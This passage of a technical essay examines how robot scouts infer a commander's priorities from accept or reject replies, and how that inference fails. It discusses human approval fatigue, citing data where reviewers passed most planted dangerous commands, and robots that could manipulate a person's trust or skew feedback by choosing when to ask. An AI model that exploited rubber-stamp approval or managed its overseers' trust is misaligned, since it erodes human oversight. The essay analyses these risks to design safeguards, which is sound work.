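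A different approach is to sort people into a few groups and learn one set of preferences per group. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), who are not the Kim and Lee of the boat study, do this with good or bad labels in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. Their method, PREC, is meant for companies that sell robots to many users. If a company trained a separate model for each user, it would have too few labels to make each model reliable, and somebody would have to validate every version of the robot's behaviour. A single version for everyone avoids both problems but ignores users with minority preferences.

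PREC works in five steps:

1. It pools recordings of the robot's motion from all users and trains a network to predict how the robot's state will change next. This uses no labels, so labelling mistakes can't affect it.
2. It creates one scorer per group on top of that network. A scorer rates each moment of a clip, averages the ratings, and turns the average into a probability that a member of the group would label the clip "good".
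3. For each user and group, it multiplies the probabilities of all the labels that the user gave. It assigns the user to the group that explains those labels best.
4. It retrains each scorer, giving full weight to labels from the group's own members and a weight of 0.05 to everyone else's. This small leak keeps a group with few members from fitting their mistakes.
5. It repeats the assignment and retraining eight times, then trains one version of the robot's behaviour for each group.

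In the third step, PREC uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each group, then commits to the most probable one. The scout makes the same calculation with its two candidate commanders, except that PREC learns from data what the candidates want.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on 30 scripted users and four simulated walking or running bodies. Each user weighed three features, such as stability and energy use, and labelled a clip "good" if the weighted sum exceeded 0.5. The researchers checked the groups with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when users are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other one. With 50 labels per user, PREC scored 0.64 for two groups and 0.54 for five. The best competing method scored 0.62 and 0.27, even though, unlike PREC, it used the true features.

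In the tests without labelling mistakes, PREC with three or five groups satisfied both the average user and the worst-off 30% better than the rival methods did. These results mostly held when the researchers altered up to 28% of the labels. On one of the four bodies, they also varied the number of labels per user. PREC clearly beat separate models for each user with 10 to 50 labels, but the separate models gave the highest average satisfaction with 500. The 50 or so replies in a Scout Exploration Game are in the range where grouping helped.

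Groups could make a robot team's first minutes with a new commander much more productive. Telling three equally likely groups apart takes 1.6 bits, or at least six replies at 0.31 bit each. Telling apart the 286 sets of weights considered earlier takes at least 27 replies. Once the team has identified the group, it could refine the weights within it. The team should also reserve some probability for commanders who fit no group, because otherwise no number of replies could correct a bad match.

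PREC's results don't yet show that this would work. All its users were scripts, each robot was a single simulated body, and Kim and colleagues leave real people and physical robots to future work. The experiments tested PREC on the users whose labels had shaped the groups, not on newcomers. Every scripted user also had the same standard of 0.5. Real commanders differ in how demanding they are, so PREC might put two with identical priorities into different groups because one says "bad" more often.

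## How the inference fails and how to test it

The update produces four weights that sum to 1 whatever the commander replies, even if the commander never read the proposals or rejected them for a reason that isn't on the list of goals. Testers can't detect these faults from the weights alone. They have to look at the replies that the estimate fails to predict, because each fault produces a different pattern of failed predictions.

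### A goal that isn't on the list

Suppose a devices-first commander hears over the radio that an enemy gun covers the eastern half of the map. The scouts can't see the gun, and avoiding it isn't one of their goals. They propose ten detours with the same features as the full detour, five in the west and five in the east. The commander accepts the western ones and refuses the eastern ones.

A scout that considers only the two usual commanders, at β = 5, ends up 98% sure that this commander puts time first. A time-first commander would give this exact series of replies only about once in 19,000 times, and a devices-first one about once in 900,000. Both explain the replies worse than a coin toss, which would produce the series once in 1,024 times. The scout is still confident because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other.

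*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this comparison as a warning. The robot estimates β together with the weights. If every set of weights fits best with a β below some threshold, the robot flags the problem and can then ask for clarification or ignore the input. In the example, a scout that started with equal probabilities for β = 5 and β = 0 would end up assigning 97% probability to β = 0. The probability it assigns to devices coming first would hardly change, because random replies contain no information about priorities.

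Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they kept it away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β. When they kept it away from their own body, which wasn't among the features, β stayed low for every set of weights. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered. The scouts would make the same kind of mistake if most of the circuits lay in the east.

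In a further study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it during a task. Estimating β led to significantly better behaviour than holding it constant when people corrected something the robot had no feature for, and the two methods did about equally well when it had one.

Accept or reject replies make the problem harder to detect. A single demonstration is a whole path, so it can look wrong under every set of weights, whereas any single reply fits some set. Even ten replies to one trade-off may not reveal the problem. Five acceptances and five refusals, for example, would fit a commander with weights of 0.50 on time, 0.35 on devices, 0.10 on exploring and 0.05 on resources, who would be exactly indifferent between the full detour and the direct route. The scouts can rule out this explanation by proposing at least four sufficiently different trade-offs, since no set of weights would make a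 commander indifferent to all of them.

The scouts also can't identify the cause from a low β. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong reply model. The scouts should therefore check whether their wrong predictions share something, such as a place, a robot or a time of day. In the example, they are all in the east. With only ten replies, some pattern will often appear by chance, so the scouts should ask the commander about it before drawing a conclusion.

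The method in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) stops updating the weights when β falls below the threshold and learns a new feature instead. A commander has little time to teach a feature during a mission. After a surprising refusal, it would be quicker to offer a short menu of reasons, such as "danger you can't see", "wrong robot" and "not now". A choice among five reasons provides up to 2.3 bits of information, compared with at most one bit from a yes or no.

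The robot can also miss a goal that is on its list of possible goals. If the replies never vary with how much a plan explores, the commander may not care about exploring or may not have looked at it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* shows that more of the same data won't settle which is true, so the robot has to name the goal and ask the commander about it.

### Accepting out of habit

The best recent measurement of habitual acceptance comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which asks users for permission before it runs commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That could be reasonable, because most of the commands are safe, so the company hired 1,053 testers and, once per session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The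 refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also published the figures to support a product change that replaces most requests with an automatic check. But even if people protecting their own files caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

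A Scout Exploration Game has about 48 proposals, which is roughly the point at which the testers' detection rate had fallen to 5%. A commander may pay more attention to routes on a map than to commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the longer plans it shows them, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

Military systems could make far greater demands. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes a Ukrainian platform that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds around the clock. It warns that exhausted analysts may rubber-stamp the results, but does not measure how often they do. Adding robots makes this worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become reflexive long before any visible failure.

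Suppose a commander accepts 86% of proposals without reading them, the same rate at which the testers let the dangerous command through, and judges the rest normally. After the commander accepts the short detour ten times, a scout should raise its probability that the commander puts devices first from 0.5 to only 0.72. A scout that assumes the commander read every proposal will raise it to nearly 1.

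If acceptance no longer depends on the proposal, that suggests the commander has stopped reading. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove this, because scouts that have learned the priorities will mostly propose good plans. Reply times also help, since an attentive commander should take longer over a close decision than an obvious one.

The main fix is to ask the commander less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who has reached the three-hundredth, and argues that safety peaks when a system asks about only some of its actions. Robots also shouldn't treat a run of acceptances as growing agreement. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a need to keep moving.

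### Priorities that change during the mission

Suppose the commander accepts the full detour six times, then refuses it four times because the team is running late. The scout that considers two possible commanders, each with fixed priorities, still assigns a probability of 0.58 to the devices-first commander and would take the full detour again.

An alarm based on β would go off here too, because neither fixed set of priorities explains the replies. The cause is visible in the order of the replies. If the commander switched from devices first to time first after the sixth reply, the probability of this series is 0.31. The scout should divide that by 18, because the switch could have happened at any of nine moments and in either direction. The result is still about 18 times the probability under coin tossing.

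The scouts should therefore check for a change over time before looking for a missing goal. If they find one, they should ask the commander, "Have your priorities changed?" instead of relying on steadily discounting old replies, which suits slow drift better than a sudden switch. Bobu and colleagues left the case of people who change their minds to later work.

### Refusals that mean "never"

A weighted sum treats every loss as one that a large enough gain can offset, but a commander may refuse some plans regardless of the gain. Suppose a commander forbids the scouts to cross a hospital's grounds, and the designers add "stays off the hospital grounds" as a fifth goal with a weight of 0.6. The other four goals share the remaining 0.4, so no gain on them can justify a plan that is certain to cross the grounds.

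But the features are averages over possible hidden maps, so a plan with a 10% chance of crossing loses only 0.06, and a modest gain in time could outweigh that. Two prohibitions also can't both have a weight above 0.5. And if a goal has no upper limit, such as a count of gold bricks, enough bricks will outweigh a prohibition with any finite weight.

Reading a prohibition as a preference also distorts the rest of the estimate. If the commander refuses a full detour only because it crosses the hospital grounds, the estimated probability that devices are the commander's top priority falls from 0.5 to 0.08, and the scout starts avoiding full detours everywhere.

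If the commander has prohibited something, the refusals will continue however attractive the rest of the plan becomes. The scout should ask "Not this time, or never?" rather than test this by offering better and better reasons to cross a hospital. Until it has an answer, it should assume "never" wherever a mistake could hurt someone, because an unnecessary detour usually only wastes time.

The planner should keep prohibitions on a separate list and remove any plan that breaks one before it scores the rest. If part of the map is hidden, the commander must also set the highest acceptable chance of a violation. Anthropic uses this kind of list for actions such as sending secret data outside. Its automatic check is designed never to approve these actions, so users who want to take one have to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves.

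### Replies that the robots have influenced

The reply model assumes that the commander's standards exist before the robots speak. In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot's actions continually change people's trust, expectations and comfort. They want robots to model these hidden states and influence them on purpose, for example by slowing down to win back a worried user's trust. Their robot would pursue both progress on the task and the person's satisfaction.

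Tsoi and colleagues recognise that any robot able to improve someone's trust can also manipulate it. They argue that the influence exists whether or not designers model it, and that designers can limit only what they have modelled. They suggest, for example, capping how fast a robot may change a person's trust. Their case for modelling the influence is convincing, but a robot that gains from a person's satisfaction also gains from managing that person. They haven't tested any of the safeguards.

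Their own evidence is preliminary. Students drove a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently, as instructed, and observers who didn't know the instructions rated the robot's performance. The ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This shows that people notice bad driving, but the study didn't measure whether bad driving changes their priorities or replies. The difference between the display groups in the 2022 game is more direct evidence that what robots tell people changes how they answer.

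The effect on learning could be large. The brief explanations in that game mentioned only a plan's main benefit. If such a message leads a time-first commander to notice only half of the short detour's delay, the chance that the commander accepts rises from 0.25 to 0.40. A scout that doesn't allow for this will need nearly twice as many replies, on average, to recognise the commander. If the message leads the commander to miss the delay completely, the chance rises to 0.57. The acceptances and refusals then almost cancel out, so the scout learns almost nothing.

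Robots can also skew the evidence by choosing when to ask. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) describes an adviser that speaks only when it estimates at least a 0.5 probability that the person will accept. This saves experts the effort of dealing with advice they would ignore. A scout team that adopted this rule would lose most of the refusals, which are often stronger evidence than acceptances.

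A commander's reply to the same plan may depend on the wording or order of the proposals. The scouts can measure this influence by varying both at random, and reduce it by always stating a plan's main drawback beside its main benefit.

### When an explicit yes is still necessary

Suppose the scouts are 95% sure that the commander puts devices first, and the highest-scoring plan is to blow one up. The estimate predicts what the commander would want, but the commander has only agreed to let a scout go and look. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that "one approval isn't a pattern" and draws the same distinction for programming assistants, whose actions can serve the user's goal without the user having authorised them.

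Separate approvals can also add up to something that nobody approved. The commander may let one scout leave the base, then a second, then a third, without agreeing to leave the base undefended. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this problem for AI agents and points out that an action may not itself contain the information needed to judge it. The scouts should therefore show the commander both what the next robot will do and what the team's position will be if the commander says yes.

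AI companies already restrict agents more when the stakes are higher. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's three levels for its Operator agent: the user confirms actions with real-world consequences, supervises the agent on sensitive sites, and cannot use it for certain high-risk tasks. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each permission request show whether the user could undo the action.

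A robot team should wait for an explicit yes before it does any of the following, however confident it is about the weights:

- use force, or do anything else that could injure someone
- destroy, cut or move something that it can't put back
- cross a limit the commander has set, or treat an old prohibition as expired
- abandon a person in its care, or commit its last reserve
- reveal its position or pass information outside the team
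- change its own list of goals, prohibitions or rules for asking
- depart substantially from a plan that the commander accepted

When a plan requires the commander's permission, the robot shouldn't treat silence or acceptance of a similar plan as a yes. If the link is down, it should choose the safest plan that doesn't require permission.

People can die while robots wait for an explicit yes. The Cipher Brief describes a Ukrainian interceptor drone that destroys incoming drones without approval for each one, because people can't react fast enough in a mass attack. In such cases, the commander can give the explicit yes in advance, for one type of target in a defined area and period. The robots still don't infer permission from replies about other plans. An explicit yes also means little if the commander gives it by reflex, which is another reason to keep these requests rare and make them look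 different from ordinary proposals.

### All four goals in the right order, and the wrong plan

The scouts can choose badly even if none of the faults above occurs. Suppose the commander's true weights are 0.60 on devices, 0.20 on time, 0.15 on resources and 0.05 on exploring. The scouts estimate 0.32, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.12, respectively. Both sets of weights rank the four priorities in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1.

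| Plan | Score with the estimated weights | Score with the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gold run | **0.510** | 0.310 |
| Middle route | 0.491 | 0.565 |
| Full detour | 0.490 | **0.655** |
| Short detour | 0.462 | 0.565 |
| Direct route | 0.390 | 0.285 |

The scout collects gold and ignores the bombs. The value lost is the true score of the best plan minus that of the chosen plan, or 0.655 − 0.310 = 0.345. Only the direct route would have been worse.

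An estimate can also rank the goals poorly and still lead to the right plan. If the scouts estimate 0.70 for devices, 0.15 for exploring, 0.10 for resources and 0.05 for time, they rank the last three goals in reverse order, and the rank correlation is 0. But they still choose the full detour and lose nothing. A team's designers should therefore judge an estimate by the plans it leads to.

### A test procedure

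In the first test, the scouts predict replies they haven't learned from. With 48 replies, they could learn from the first 32 and predict the last 16. The testers should keep the replies in their original order, because mixing early and late replies would hide a change of priorities.

The average of −log₂ of the probability that the scouts gave to each actual reply is a better score than the share of replies they predicted correctly. If a commander accepts 90% of proposals, always predicting "accept" is right 90% of the time, even with no knowledge of the commander's priorities. With the log score, lower is better. If the scouts gave "accept" a probability of 0.8, they score 0.32 bit when the commander accepts and 2.32 bits when the commander rejects. For the commander who accepts 90%, always giving "accept" a probability of 0.9 scores an average of 0.47 bit per reply, so the scouts have to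 score lower than that. Sixteen replies from one commander are too few for a reliable result, so the testers need to pool replies from many commanders.

This test can't detect habitual acceptance, because a commander who accepts everything is perfectly predictable. The second test therefore measures the value lost on new maps. It requires known priorities, which experimenters can assign, as Yuan and colleagues did. Bobu and colleagues similarly showed each participant the desired path before teaching began. With a real commander, testers can show pairs of complete plans after the mission, without time pressure, and count how often the commander prefers the plan the scouts score higher.

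The third test is to plant proposals that the commander should refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes this procedure for reviewers of AI agents. The testers insert harmless but clearly wrong proposals and block them before they take effect. For the scouts, a suitable plan would be worse than the direct route on every goal. A commander who reads only half the proposals has a 3% chance of catching all five planted ones, so five correct refusals are good evidence of attention. The testers should spread the planted proposals across the session, because attention may fade.

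Planted proposals also test the reply model. At β = 5, the model predicts that a devices-first commander will accept a plan worth zero on every goal 26% of the time when the alternative is the direct route. An attentive person would almost never accept such a plan, so a formula fitted to close decisions may be badly wrong about obvious ones.

Bad proposals are useful for learning too. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) examined three models that score robot behaviour and had learned mostly from successful examples. All three overrated behaviour that people would penalise, such as unsafe contact, and adding even a modest number of bad examples improved them. Showing such examples on a real robot can be dangerous, so the participants in *Asking Smarter Questions* judged simulated motions. On a live mission, deliberately planted bad proposals would also waste time and could damage trust,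 so they belong mainly in training, and commanders should know that tests happen.

Testers should also introduce the other faults. They could give some commanders a danger zone that the scouts don't know about, change the priorities of others halfway through, and forbid a third group to enter an area. An unchanged group would show how often the scouts raise false alarms. Testers should measure how many replies the scouts need to notice each fault and whether they identify the right one.

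The last test would compare literal and pragmatic learning with real people. The experimenters would randomly assign commanders to scouts that interpret replies either literally or pragmatically, with the same displays and proposal rules. They would have to tune the step size separately for each kind of scout in a pilot study, because the pragmatic correction otherwise acts partly as a larger step. Half the commanders in each group should see the scouts' current estimate and know that the scouts learn from replies, since commanders can most plausibly teach the scouts under those conditions.

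Having the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per group, and Yuan and colleagues analysed 45. An easier first step would be to interpret their recorded replies both literally and pragmatically and see which reading better predicts each student's next reply. Those students played with pragmatic scouts, so the recordings can't show how the proposals and replies would have developed with literal ones.
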